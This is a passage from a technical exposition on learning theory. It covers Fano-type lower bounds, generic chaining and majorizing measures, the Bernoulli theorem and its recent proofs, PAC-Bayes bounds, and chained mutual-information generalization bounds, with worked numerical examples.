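If the candidates are pairwise more than $2r$ apart, a learner that comes within $r$ of the true candidate identifies it. So when $\Delta$ is well below $\ln M$, every learner often has an error of at least $r$.

For Lipschitz functions, suppose $n=1{,}000{,}000$ and $[0,1]$ is divided into 200 equal pieces. Each candidate $f$ equals $1/2$ except for a tent of height $1/400$ on some of the pieces. Inputs are uniform, and the label is 1 with probability $f(x)$ and 0 otherwise. We can greedily choose at least $e^{25}$ of the $2^{200}$ candidates so that every two differ on more than 50 pieces. The squared distance between any two of these is at most $1/480{,}000$, so $\Delta$ is about $4n/480{,}000\approx8.3$, and any learner picks the wrong candidate with probability at least 0.64.

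The resulting lower bound on the expected excess risk is about 0.00000008, over a thousand times smaller than the 0.0001 above, which left out constants. As $n$ grows, both shrink at the same rate. The number of pieces must grow like $n^{1/3}$, so the squared distances fall like $n^{-2/3}$.

This argument needs candidates that are all close together, which usually takes a construction made for the class. Yang and Barron showed in 1999 that the ordinary metric entropy is often enough. They cover the class with $N(\eta)$ balls and compare each candidate's sample distribution with an equal mixture of those of the centres. The relative entropy is at most $\ln N(\eta)$ plus a constant times $n\eta^2$, and this can replace $\Delta$ in Fano's inequality. Balancing the two terms and then choosing a packing with a few times as much entropy gives a lower bound $r^2$ determined, up to constants, by

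$$\ln N(r)=nr^2 .$$

For entropy of order $r^{-p}$, the solution is again $n^{-2/(2+p)}$, so the upper and lower rates match when $p<2$. The method is too crude for a class with $k$ parameters, because the entropy $k\ln(1/r)$ hardly changes between nearby radii. In that case we can use a local packing instead. A ball of radius $2r$ contains at least $2^k$ hypotheses that are pairwise more than $r$ apart, and Fano's inequality then gives a lower bound of order $k/n$.

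For $p>2$ the optimal rate depends on whether the class contains $f^*$. If it does, least squares over the centres of a single cover of radius $r$ has excess risk of order $r^2+\ln N(r)/n$, and the best choice of $r$ again gives $n^{-2/(2+p)}$. If it does not, Rakhlin and colleagues found that the optimal rate is in general slower. At $p=4$ their procedure has rate $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/3}$ when the class contains $f^*$.

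Fat-shattering also gives lower bounds, but with squared loss, the functions that shatter a set may overshoot their levels by so much that the squared penalty in the offset complexity can cancel the whole bound. Jia and colleagues therefore require each function to lie close to one of two fixed values at every point. This gapped dimension can be smaller than the ordinary one, but it still controls covering numbers. If it grows like $r^{-p}$, the offset complexity is at least of order $n^{p/(p+2)}$ up to logarithms, or $n^{-2/(2+p)}$ per example. From this they derive a lower bound for online regression with inputs known in advance. The bound holds for every bounded class, but the outcomes may range over $[-2,2]$ while the functions stay in $[-1,1]$.

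## Generic chaining: a probability measure in place of a count

The union bound doesn't have to treat all hypotheses alike. Suppose that the class is an infinite list $h_1,h_2,\dots$, and choose weights $p_k$ that add up to at most 1 before seeing the data. If we allow $h_k$ a failure probability of $\delta p_k$, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $k$ at once,

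$$|L_D(h_k)-L_S(h_k)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p_k)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With weights $p_k=6/(\pi^2k^2)$, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.014 for the first hypothesis and 0.040 for the millionth. Generic chaining uses unequal weights like these at every scale of a chain and takes them from a probability measure on the class.

### A set on which Dudley's integral fails

Let $g_1,g_2,\dots$ be independent standard Gaussian variables, and let $X_k=g_k/\sqrt{1+\ln k}$. This process belongs to the points $t_k=e_k/\sqrt{1+\ln k}$, where $e_k$ is the $k$-th coordinate vector, because the standard deviation of $X_j-X_k$ is the Euclidean distance between $t_j$ and $t_k$. For $u\ge2$,

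$$\Pr[X_k>u]\le e^{-u^2(1+\ln k)/2}\le\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{k^2} .$$

The sum over $k$ is at most $1.65\,e^{-u^2/2}$, and integrating over $u$ shows that the expected supremum is below 2.1.

Dudley's integral is nevertheless infinite. The first $m$ points lie at least $\sqrt{2/(1+\ln m)}$ apart, so a cover at radius $r$ needs at least about $e^{1/(2r^2)}$ balls. The square root of the entropy then grows like $1/r$, so its integral diverges at zero. This is the borderline case $p=2$, where every scale contributes equally, and here there are infinitely many scales. The divergence is very slow, since the integral for the first $m$ points grows like $\ln\ln m$.

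The covering number at a small radius is huge because of the points $t_k$ with large $k$, but those points are close to the origin. A chain that starts at the origin reaches $t_k$ in a single step of length $1/\sqrt{1+\ln k}$, so the large count is needed only for points with short steps.

A measure $\mu$ can take account of this. Put half of the mass at the origin, which is the limit of the points, and mass $3/(\pi^2k^2)$ at $t_k$. (Adding the origin leaves the supremum unchanged, because it is almost surely positive.) A ball around $t_k$ always contains $t_k$, and it contains the origin once its radius reaches $1/\sqrt{1+\ln k}$. Writing $B(t,r)$ for the ball of radius $r$ around $t$, we get

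$$\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\ln\frac1{\mu(B(t_k,r))}}\;dr\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln k+1.2}{1+\ln k}}+1.3\sqrt{\ln2}<2.5$$

for every $k$, where 1.3 is slightly more than the diameter of the set. The mass at the origin matters here. Without it, a ball around a distant $t_k$ contains little besides other distant points, and the integral grows like $\ln\ln k$.

### Integrate first, then take the worst point

The Fernique–Talagrand functional of an index set $T$ is

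$$\inf_\mu\,\sup_{t\in T}\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\mu(B(t,r))}}\;dr ,$$

where the infimum runs over all probability measures on $T$. A majorizing measure is one for which the supremum is finite. Fernique showed in the 1970s that this functional bounds the expected supremum of a sub-Gaussian process, up to a constant.

To compare the Fernique–Talagrand functional with Dudley's integral, fix a radius $r$. Spreading the mass equally over the centres of a smallest cover gives every ball of radius $r$ a mass of at least $1/N(r)$. No measure can give them all more than $1/N(2r)$, since there are at least $N(2r)$ points whose balls of radius $r$ are disjoint. Up to constants, Dudley's integral takes the worst point at each radius and then integrates over radii, while the Fernique–Talagrand functional integrates over radii at each point and then takes the worst point. The functional is at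 most a constant times Dudley's integral, because one can mix the measures for radii $1/2,1/4,1/8,\dots$ with geometrically decreasing weights.

Talagrand later replaced the measure by a sequence of finite sets $T_0,T_1,\dots$ with $|T_0|=1$ and $|T_k|\le2^{2^k}$, and defined

$$\gamma_2(T)=\inf_{(T_k)}\,\sup_{t\in T}\sum_{k\ge0}2^{k/2}\,\mathrm{dist}(t,T_k) .$$

The sizes may grow as 1, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. Dudley's method fixes the radii and counts the centres, whereas here we fix the number of centres and let the distance to the nearest one vary from point to point. The factor $2^{k/2}$ is the square root of $\log_2|T_k|$, which is the factor that a union bound usually introduces. The two functionals agree up to a constant. To show one direction, we can build a measure by giving $T_k$ total mass $2^{-k-1}$ and dividing it equally among its points.

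In the example above, let $T_0$ be the origin and let $T_k$ contain the origin and the first $2^{2^k}-1$ points. The point farthest from $T_k$ is at distance about $1.2\cdot2^{-k/2}$, so a sum that used the worst point at each level would grow by about 1.2 per level. But a fixed $t_j$ stays at distance $1/\sqrt{1+\ln j}$ only until some $T_k$ includes it, and its terms are zero after that, so its sum is at most 4.1.

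### Proof of the upper bound

Let $X_t$ be a sub-Gaussian process on a finite set $T$, with scale $\rho(s,t)$ for $X_s-X_t$. Let $\pi_k(t)$ be the point of $T_k$ nearest to $t$, and let $t_0$ be the only point of $T_0$. As before, $X_t-X_{t_0}$ is the sum of the links $X_{\pi_k(t)}-X_{\pi_{k-1}(t)}$. Allow each link at level $k$ to be as large as $u2^{k/2}$ times its own length. A given link exceeds this with probability at most $e^{-u^22^{k-1}}$, and level $k$ has at most $2^{2^k}2^{2^{k-1}}\le2^{2^{k+1}}$ links. The probability that any link is too large is therefore at most

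$$\sum_{k\ge1}2^{2^{k+1}}e^{-u^22^{k-1}},$$

which is 0.39 at $u=2$ and about 0.002 at $u=3$. If none is too large, then for every $t$

$$X_t-X_{t_0}\le u\sum_{k\ge1}2^{k/2}\big(\mathrm{dist}(t,T_k)+\mathrm{dist}(t,T_{k-1})\big)\le(1+\sqrt2)\,u\sum_{k\ge0}2^{k/2}\,\mathrm{dist}(t,T_k) .$$

Taking the supremum over $t$, integrating over $u$ and choosing the best sets $T_k$ gives $\mathbb{E}\sup X_t\le5\gamma_2(T)$. Generalization gaps have scale $\rho/\sqrt n$, so the expected largest gap in a class $H$ is at most $5\gamma_2(H)/\sqrt n$.

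### Why the lower bound is harder

Talagrand proved in 1987 that for Gaussian processes the bound is always right up to a constant:

$$c\,\gamma_2(T)\le\mathbb{E}\sup_{t\in T}X_t\le C\,\gamma_2(T),$$

where $c$ and $C$ don't depend on $T$. For the upper bound, any convenient sequence of sets will do. For the lower bound we start with an arbitrary set and know only its expected supremum, and from that we have to construct a good sequence. Sudakov's inequality doesn't get us far, because it uses only a single scale and we need the sum over all of them.

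Chu and Raginsky (2023), in *Majorizing Measures, Codes, and Information*, give a proof that follows constructions by Talagrand and Bednorz. It uses a stronger form of Sudakov's inequality. Suppose that $t_1,\dots,t_m$ are pairwise at least $a$ apart, and that $H_i$ is a finite set of points within a small fixed fraction of $a$ from $t_i$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{t\in H_1\cup\dots\cup H_m}X_t\ge c\,a\sqrt{\ln m}+\min_i\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{t\in H_i}X_t .$$

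The contribution from separation at scale $a$ adds to the contribution from within the small sets, so we keep it when we move to the next scale.

The construction cuts $T$ into pieces greedily. We find the small ball with the largest expected supremum, cut out a larger ball around the same centre, and repeat on what is left. When we cut the $i$-th piece, each of the $i-1$ earlier pieces contains a small ball whose expected supremum is at least as large as that of any small ball still available. By the inequality, passing from the whole set to a small ball in the $i$-th piece lowers the expected supremum by at least a constant times $a\sqrt{\ln i}$. We then cut each piece in the same way at successively finer scales. For any point $t$, the drops along the nested pieces that contain it add up to at most a constant times the expected supremum of $T$. If $t$ lies in piece number $i_k$ at scale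 $a_k$, this bounds $\sum_ka_k\sqrt{\ln i_k}$. Giving the $i$-th piece a share of the mass of order $1/i^2$ then produces the measure.

Zadik (2026) reports in *A Bayesian Proof and Interpretation of Talagrand's Majorizing Measure Theorem* that many readers found Talagrand's original proof opaque and that most later work has gone into the lower bound. Liu's and Zadik's proofs use information theory.

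The theorem shows that chaining can avoid the extra logarithm for linear functions with $\|w\|\le B$ and $\|x\|\le C$, where Dudley's integral gives $BC\ln n/\sqrt n$ although the true order is at most $BC/\sqrt n$. If we replace the signs in the Rademacher complexity by Gaussian variables, the expected supremum is still at most $BC/\sqrt n$, by the same calculation. The theorem's lower bound then implies that $\gamma_2$ is at most of order $BC$ in the sample distance, so there are sets $T_k$ for which chaining gives a bound of order $BC/\sqrt n$, though we haven't constructed them.

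The lower bound doesn't hold for every sub-Gaussian process, since a process that is always zero is sub-Gaussian for any distance. Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *A Remark on the Majorizing Measures Theorem for General Processes*, extend the bound to processes of the form $X\cdot t$, where $X$ is a random vector with mean zero. They show that if the relative entropy between $X+\theta$ and $X+\eta$ is at most $K\|\theta-\eta\|^2$ for some constant $K$, then the expected supremum is at least of order $\gamma_2(T)/\sqrt K$. Vectors with independent two-sided exponential coordinates satisfy this condition with a $K$ that doesn't depend on the dimension.

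### Long descriptions for unlikely points

Chu and Raginsky interpret the measure as a code, developing an idea from an unpublished preprint by Andreas Maurer. If the code gives short words to regions of large mass, $\log_2(1/\mu(B(t,r)))$ is roughly the number of bits needed to locate $t$ to within $r$. Any uniquely decodable code with word lengths $\ell(s)$ satisfies the Kraft–McMillan inequality $\sum_s2^{-\ell(s)}\le1$. We can therefore allow each $s$ a failure probability of $\delta2^{-\ell(s)}$, and by the union bound the total failure probability is at most $\delta$.

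With a separate code for each resolution $2^{-k}$, and word length $\ell_k(t)$ for the rounded version of $t$, the expected supremum on a set of diameter 1 is at most of order

$$\sup_{t\in T}\sum_{k\ge1}2^{-k}\sqrt{\ell_k(t)} .$$

If all words at a given resolution have the same length, about $\log_2N(2^{-k})$ bits, this is Dudley's sum. A variable-length code can do better. In the Gaussian example, the origin takes one bit, the tenth point nine bits and the millionth point 42. The millionth point is only 0.26 from the origin, so it needs its long word only at resolutions finer than that. At coarser resolutions, the origin's one-bit word is good enough. The millionth point's distance from the origin times the square root of its number of bits is 1.68, nearly the same as the 1.65 for the tenth point.

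Chu and Raginsky show that if finer codes refine coarser ones and words never get shorter, replacing the word length $\ell_k$ by the number of extra bits $\ell_k-\ell_{k-1}$ lowers the sum by at most a factor of two. In their proof of the lower bound, the $i$-th piece of the greedy partition gets about $2\log_2(i+1)$ extra bits.

### PAC-Bayes and its chained form

Some learners output a probability distribution $Q$ on the class and draw a hypothesis from it. PAC-Bayes bounds for such learners compare $Q$ with a prior $P$, fixed before seeing the data, through the relative entropy $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. They rest on the inequality $\mathbb{E}_Q\varphi\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_Pe^\varphi$, which holds for any function $\varphi$ for which both sides make sense. Take $\varphi(h)=\lambda X_h$, where $X_h$ is the generalization gap. For losses between 0 and 1, the average of $\mathbb{E}_Pe^{\lambda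 X_h}$ over samples is at most $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}X_h\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8n} .$$

The best $\lambda$ makes the right-hand side $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta))/(2n)}$. Strictly, we have to fix $\lambda$ in advance, but trying a grid of values loosens the bound only slightly. If $Q$ always returns $h_k$, the relative entropy is $\ln(1/P(h_k))$, and we recover the weighted union bound. If $P$ has a density and $Q$ always returns the same hypothesis, the relative entropy is infinite.

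Audibert and Bousquet combined PAC-Bayes with generic chaining in 2007. In simplified form, the idea is to round the random hypothesis to a sequence of nested nets. Let $Q_k$ be the distribution of the rounded hypothesis $\pi_k(h)$, and choose a prior $P_k$ on the net at level $k$. Applying the PAC-Bayes argument to the links at each level, with failure probability $\delta_k$, gives a bound of order

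$$\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{k\ge1}2^{-k}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(Q_k\|P_k)+\ln(1/\delta_k)} .$$

When $Q$ returns a single $h$, the relative entropy at level $k$ is $\ln(1/P_k(\pi_k(h)))$, and the bound becomes a generic chaining bound. A large relative entropy at a fine scale adds little to the bound because its factor $2^{-k}$ is small.

Suppose the hypotheses have one parameter in $[0,1]$ and the loss changes by at most the change in the parameter. Let $P$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and $Q$ uniform on an interval of width $w$. Without the confidence terms, the ordinary bound is $\sqrt{\ln(1/w)/(2n)}$, which is $2.6/\sqrt n$ at $w=0.000001$ and grows without limit as $w$ shrinks. The chained bound divides $[0,1]$ into $2^k$ equal intervals at level $k$ and rounds each parameter to the midpoint of its interval. The relative entropy at level $k$ is at most $k\ln2$ and the links have length $2^{-k-1}$, so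 the sum is at most $0.8/\sqrt n$ for every $w$.

### Random signs instead of Gaussian variables

Rademacher complexity involves random signs, so Talagrand's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. For a set $V$ of loss vectors on $n$ sample points, let

$$b(V)=\mathbb{E}\sup_{v\in V}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_iv_i=n\,\mathrm{Rad}(V) .$$

This is the expected supremum of a Bernoulli process. It is at most $5\gamma_2(V)$ in the Euclidean distance, because signed sums are sub-Gaussian, but it can be much smaller. Hu, Wang and Wu (2026), in *A Chaining Approach to Canonical Processes with Log-Concave Tails*, consider the points $e_1,\dots,e_m$, for which the supremum is the largest of $m$ signs and so never exceeds 1. With independent standard Gaussian variables in place of the signs, it would average about 4.9 for $m$ equal to one million. In learning, these points are the loss vectors of a class in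 which each hypothesis errs on exactly one training example.

No other functional of the Euclidean distances would work either. The points $e_1,\dots,e_m$ are all $\sqrt2$ apart, and so are $m$ orthogonal vectors with entries $\pm1/\sqrt N$ in $N$ dimensions. When $N$ is much larger than $m$, the signed sums of their entries behave like independent Gaussian variables, so the expected supremum is about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$. Pathak and Zhivotovskiy's condition also fails for signs, because a slightly shifted sign takes values that the original never takes, which makes the relative entropy infinite.

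Random signs also satisfy a bound that Gaussian variables don't. A signed sum is never larger than $\|v\|_1=\sum_i|v_i|$. Talagrand conjectured that this bound and chaining together are always enough, and Bednorz and Latała proved it in 2014. Their theorem, now called the Bernoulli theorem, states that there are sets $V_1$ and $V_2$ such that every $v\in V$ is a sum $a+w$ with $a\in V_1$ and $w\in V_2$, and

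$$\sup_{a\in V_1}\|a\|_1+\gamma_2(V_2)\le C\,b(V) .$$

The converse follows from $b(V)\le b(V_1)+b(V_2)$ by applying the two elementary bounds to the two terms. So for any class, the best decomposition of this kind gives the Rademacher complexity up to a constant factor. The part $a$ accounts for large effects on a few sample points, as in the class whose hypotheses each err once, and the part $w$ accounts for effects spread over many points.

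### New proofs in 2026

Bednorz and Latała's proof is long and technical. Liu and Zadik (2026), in *A Bayesian Proof of the Bernoulli Theorem*, replace its partitions by an estimation problem. Draw a vector $x$ from $V$ at random, add independent Cauchy noise of scale $t$ to every coordinate, and try to recover $x$. Measure the error of an estimate $\hat x$ by

$$\sum_i\min\!\Big(1,\frac{(x_i-\hat x_i)^2}{t^2}\Big) .$$

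Liu and Zadik show that $b(V)$ is at least $1/(4\pi)$ times the integral, over all $t$, of the smallest achievable average error. An inequality between information and error for Cauchy noise relates this integral to how much information is needed to describe $x$ approximately, and good approximate descriptions then yield the decomposition. Their theorem also covers the case where the distribution of the maximizing vector is fixed in advance, a result that was new for random signs. ChatGPT Pro produced the first proof sketch of the Cauchy noise inequality.

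Liu and Zadik also report that an internal OpenAI model independently found another proof while they were writing. They cite it as *Short proof of the Bernoulli conjecture* and list the model as its author.

Bednorz, Martynek and Meller (2026), in *A short proof of the Bernoulli decomposition theorem*, stay closer to the original proof but simplify how it partitions the set. At each stage they clip every coordinate to an interval around a current centre. Moving to a new centre and a finer scale splits the clipped coordinate into two increasing functions. Together, these functions preserve distances to within a factor of $\sqrt2$, which the proof uses to cover the set with few balls. Dropping the coarser one can't raise the expected supremum, and the proof uses this to show that the expected supremum falls from one stage to the next.

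Random signs have a majorizing-measure formula too. Hu, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Majorizing Measures for Canonical Processes with Log-Concave Tails*, prove that $b(V)$ equals, up to constants,

$$\inf_\nu\max_{x\in V}\int_0^\infty-\ln\sum_{y\in V}\nu(y)e^{-D_t(x,y)}\,dt,\qquad D_t(x,y)=\sum_i\min\!\Big(1,\frac{(x_i-y_i)^2}{t^2}\Big),$$

for any finite $V$, where $\nu$ is a probability measure on $V$. Removing the cap of 1 gives the corresponding formula for Gaussian variables. For $e_1,\dots,e_m$ and uniform $\nu$, the capped $D_t$ is at most $2\min(1,1/t^2)$, so the integral is at most 4 for any $m$. Without the cap, the integrand is at most the smaller of $\ln m$ and $2/t^2$, and the integral is at most $2\sqrt{2\ln m}$.

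### Can anyone compute it?

Both functionals are infima over enormous collections, of measures or of sequences of sets, and for most hypothesis classes nobody knows the minimizer. In 2021, Borst and colleagues developed a convex optimization approach for finite sets. But a measure on a finite set has one weight per point, and a class of VC dimension 10 may produce up to about $2.7\times10^{33}$ loss vectors on 10,000 examples. A more direct way to find the Rademacher complexity of a class is to draw random signs and search for the hypothesis that correlates best with them, although this search is also hard for many classes.

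An upper bound doesn't need the minimizer, because any measure gives a valid one. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Simultaneous Pointwise Majorization for Mixed Tail Processes*, go further and drop the supremum over the class. Fix a measure $\mu$ and a reference hypothesis $h_0$ before seeing the data. For generalization gaps, their theorem implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

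$$|X_h-X_{h_0}|\le\frac{C}{\sqrt n}\left(\int_0^{4\rho(h,h_0)}\sqrt{\ln\frac1{\mu(B(h,r))}}\,dr+\rho(h,h_0)\sqrt{\ln\frac e\delta}\right).$$

This bound holds for all hypotheses at once, so it holds for the one the algorithm returns. For that hypothesis, the bound depends only on the mass nearby and the distance from $h_0$, not on how complicated the class is elsewhere.

The theorem gives no value for $C$, and using it still requires a bound on the mass of small balls around the learned hypothesis. If that mass shrinks like $r^d$, where $d$ is the pointwise dimension at $h$, the generalization bound is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ when $h$ is at distance about 1 from $h_0$. A uniform measure on a $k$-dimensional parameter space usually gives $d=k$, so the bound is no better than one obtained by counting parameters. To do better, one has to guess before training where the algorithm is likely to end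 up, and put more mass there.

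## Mutual information bounds and their chained form

On average, the best prior for a PAC-Bayes bound is the distribution of the algorithm's output over all possible training samples. Nobody can compute this prior without knowing the data distribution, but it leads to another measure of complexity, in which the penalty depends only on how much information the output contains about the particular training sample. The penalty is zero for an algorithm that ignores its data, however rich the class. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues contrast this approach with algorithmic stability, which also analyses the algorithm but usually has to allow for every possible training set, however unlikely.

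Let $W$ be the hypothesis that a possibly randomized algorithm returns on the sample $S$. The relative entropy $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is the average, under $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. It is zero if $P$ and $Q$ agree, and infinite if $P$ gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under $Q$. Mutual information is the relative entropy between the actual pair and an independent one:

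$$I(W;S)=\mathrm{KL}(P_{W,S}\,\|\,P_W\otimes P_S)=\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{W|S}\,\|\,P_W) .$$

The product $P_W\otimes P_S$ describes a hypothesis trained on one sample and paired with another. If $W$ takes finitely many values with probabilities $p_w$, the mutual information is at most the entropy $H(W)=\sum_wp_w\ln(1/p_w)$, with equality for deterministic algorithms. Both are in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

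### From information to a bound on the gap

The derivation uses the same variational formula as the PAC-Bayes bound, $\mathbb{E}_Pf\le\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+\ln\mathbb{E}_Qe^f$. Take $P$ to be the joint distribution of $W$ and $S$, $Q$ the product distribution, and $f=\lambda X_W$, where $X_W$ is the generalization gap. Under $Q$ the hypothesis doesn't depend on the sample, so for losses between 0 and 1 the gap has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with scale $1/(2\sqrt n)$. Hence

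$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}X_W\le I(W;S)+\frac{\lambda^2}{8n},$$

and choosing the best positive and negative $\lambda$ gives

$$|\mathbb{E}X_W|\le\sqrt{\frac{I(W;S)}{2n}} .$$

Russo and Zou introduced this bound in 2015, and Xu and Raginsky extended it to infinite classes in 2017. For a class of $M$ hypotheses, $I(W;S)\le H(W)\le\ln M$, so the bound is at most $\sqrt{\ln M/(2n)}$, which is the finite-class bound without its confidence term. The mutual information bound is smaller than this when the algorithm favours a few hypotheses or chooses partly at random. If the output has 10 bits of mutual information with a sample of 10,000 examples, the expected gap is at most 0.019, whatever the size of the class.

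The guarantee covers only the average over samples, so large positive and negative gaps may cancel. Asadi and colleagues show that adding $\ln2$ to the mutual information gives a bound on the average absolute gap. Their bound on the probability of a large gap is much weaker than the one from uniform convergence. For a finite class, the gap exceeds $\sqrt{(I(W;S)+u)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $(I(W;S)+\ln2)/(I(W;S)+u)$, which falls like $1/u$ instead of exponentially. In the example with 10 bits, the bound on the average gap is 0.019, but the bound that holds with 95% probability is 0.087.

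### Infinite information, one example at a time

If the algorithm is deterministic and its output has a continuous distribution, $I(W;S)$ is infinite, because the sample determines $W$ exactly and writing down an exact real number takes infinitely many digits. This happens even when the algorithm computes the average of a Gaussian sample, which hardly overfits. For thresholds on an infinite domain, if an algorithm always returns a threshold consistent with the data, no finite bound on its mutual information holds for all distributions. Rounding the output makes the information finite, but the bound then depends on the number of bits, like the bound obtained by counting the hypotheses a computer can represent.

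Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, apply the argument to one example at a time. Because the training loss is an average, the expected gap is the average over $i$ of the difference between the expected loss of $W$ on a new example and its expected loss on $z_i$. Bounding each difference separately gives

$$|\mathbb{E}X_W|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\frac{I(W;z_i)}{2}} .$$

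The individual-sample bound is never worse than the original bound when the examples are independent, because the terms $I(W;z_i)$ then add up to at most $I(W;S)$, and an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. The sum can be much smaller than $I(W;S)$. Suppose the examples are fair coin flips and the output depends only on whether the number of heads is even. The output carries one bit of information about the sample but none about any single flip, so the individual-sample bound and the expected gap are both zero.

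The mutual information between the average of $n$ Gaussian numbers with variance $\sigma^2$ and any one of them is $\frac12\ln\frac{n}{n-1}$, or about $1/(2n)$. A version of the argument for squared loss then bounds the expected generalization gap by about $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/n}$, while the true gap is $2\sigma^2/n$. With $\sigma=1$ and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.014 and the gap is 0.0002.

### At most one bit per example

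The infinite values arise because a single draw from a continuous distribution contains infinite information. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid this with a ghost sample. They draw $n$ pairs of examples, and a fair coin flip $U_i$ determines which member of the $i$-th pair goes into the training sample. The conditional information $I(W;U\mid\tilde Z)$ measures how much the output reveals about the coin flips to someone who knows all the pairs $\tilde Z$, and it is at most $n$ bits. An algorithm whose output reveals ten of its training examples and nothing else has conditional information of ten bits.

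With the pairs held fixed, the loss on the ghost sample minus the loss on the training sample is an average of $n$ randomly signed numbers between $-1$ and $1$. Its scale is at most $1/\sqrt n$, so the same derivation gives

$$|\mathbb{E}X_W|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(W;U\mid\tilde Z)}{n}} .$$

The constant is twice as large as before, but the conditional information never exceeds the ordinary kind, since $I(W;S)=I(W;\tilde Z)+I(W;U\mid\tilde Z)$. When the training loss is close to zero, a second bound is much better:

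$$\mathbb{E}L_D(W)\le2\,\mathbb{E}L_S(W)+\frac{3\,I(W;U\mid\tilde Z)}{n} .$$

For ten disclosed examples out of 10,000, the first bound is 0.037. The second is 0.002 if the training loss is zero.

### Does a logarithm remain for VC classes?

Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that for every class of VC dimension $d$, some algorithm that minimizes the training loss has conditional information of at most $d\ln n+2$. With $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, the resulting bound on the expected gap is 0.14, which is close to the 0.13 from counting labelings and has the same unwanted logarithm.

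The choice of algorithm matters here because, as *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021) points out, an algorithm can minimize the training loss and still encode the coins in digits of its output that don't affect predictions. Evaluated conditional information avoids this by measuring only the information about the coins contained in the losses on the $2n$ points. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of possible loss vectors, so this quantity is of order $d\log n$ for every algorithm that chooses from the class.

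Steinke and Zakynthinou conjectured that some algorithm achieves conditional information of order $d$. Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes*, refuted this for proper learners, whose output must belong to the class, even when some hypothesis in the class makes no errors. If the conditional information and $n$ times the training loss were both bounded by functions of $d$, the second bound above would make the expected error of order $1/n$. By Markov's inequality, a sample of order $1/\varepsilon$ would then give error $\varepsilon$ with any fixed probability. But for some classes, every proper learner needs a sample of order $(d/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The logarithm disappears for others, including thresholds.

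*The optimal information complexity of VC Learning* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026) constructs an improper learner whose evaluated conditional information is of order $d$ when some hypothesis in the class is always right. The algorithm shuffles the data, splits them into five parts, trains a base learner on each part and takes a majority vote. Rare errors can carry a lot of information in total, and voting reduces it by making them rarer. If a single learner errs at each of $d2^j$ points with probability $2^{-j}$, it makes $d$ errors on average, but the uncertainty about where they fall is about $dj$ bits, and $j$ can be of order $\log n$. The majority errs only where several learners do, so its probability of error at each of the $d2^j$ points is of order $2^{-2j}$. The uncertainty is then of order $dj2^{-j}$, and its sum over all $j$ is of order $d$.

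The constants are very large. If the base learner's error after $m$ examples is at most $d/m$, as for the directed-edge strategy, the theorem gives a bound of $9{,}600d$ bits. This is smaller than $d\log_2n$ bits only when $n$ exceeds $2^{9600}$. It also remains open whether any learner can achieve order $d$ for the original conditional information.

### One information term per link

The bounds so far do not use the distance between hypotheses. One way to use it is to round $W$ to the nearest centre of a cover, but a single radius again means trading rounding error against mutual information. Asadi and colleagues instead combine mutual information with chaining.

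Let $\rho$ be the largest difference in loss on any example. For each level $k$, partition the class into cells that each fit inside a ball of radius $2^{-k}$, so that every cell lies within a single cell of the level before. Start at a level $k_0$ where one cell contains the whole class. Let $[W]_k$ be the cell that contains $W$, and $\pi_k(W)$ the centre of its ball. As in the proof of Dudley's bound, $X_W$ is the gap of the starting centre, which has mean zero, plus the sum of the links $X_{\pi_k(W)}-X_{\pi_{k-1}(W)}$, whose scale is at most $3\cdot2^{-k}/\sqrt n$ for any fixed pair of centres. The error left after $m$ levels is at most $2\cdot2^{-m}$, so it vanishes in the limit. Since the partitions are nested, $[W]_k$ determines both ends of the link. We can therefore apply the ordinary information bound to the link, with $[W]_k$ as the algorithm's output, and the sum over levels is

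$$\mathbb{E}X_W\le\frac{3\sqrt2}{\sqrt n}\sum_{k>k_0}2^{-k}\sqrt{I([W]_k;S)} .$$

The information at level $k$ is at most the logarithm of the number of cells, so in the worst case the bound has the form of Dudley's sum. The bound is smaller if the algorithm is noisy or its output usually falls in a few cells. As $k$ grows, $I([W]_k;S)$ approaches $I(W;S)$, which may be infinite, but the sum stays finite if the information grows slowly enough. In a bounded class with finitely many parameters, the information grows at most linearly with $k$ while the weights halve at each level, so the bound is finite even for deterministic algorithms.

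Chaining doesn't always help. If all hypotheses are at distance 1 from one another, no intermediate cells are possible, and the chained bound is three times the ordinary one even without the links of length zero. Clerico, Shidani and colleagues (2022) derive chained versions of several other bounds in *Chained Generalisation Bounds*, including one based on the Wasserstein distance. They find no general rule about which version is tighter, but chaining works especially well when the algorithm's outputs are concentrated.

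### A noisy choice on a circle

Asadi and colleagues give an example in which the chained mutual information bound is far tighter than either the chaining bound or the mutual information bound alone. The data consist of one pair $G=(G_1,G_2)$ of independent standard Gaussian variables. The hypotheses are the points $t$ of the unit circle, and the gap of $t$ is the inner product $t\cdot G$. With probability $\varepsilon$, the algorithm returns the direction of $G$, which has the largest gap. Otherwise it returns a uniformly random direction.

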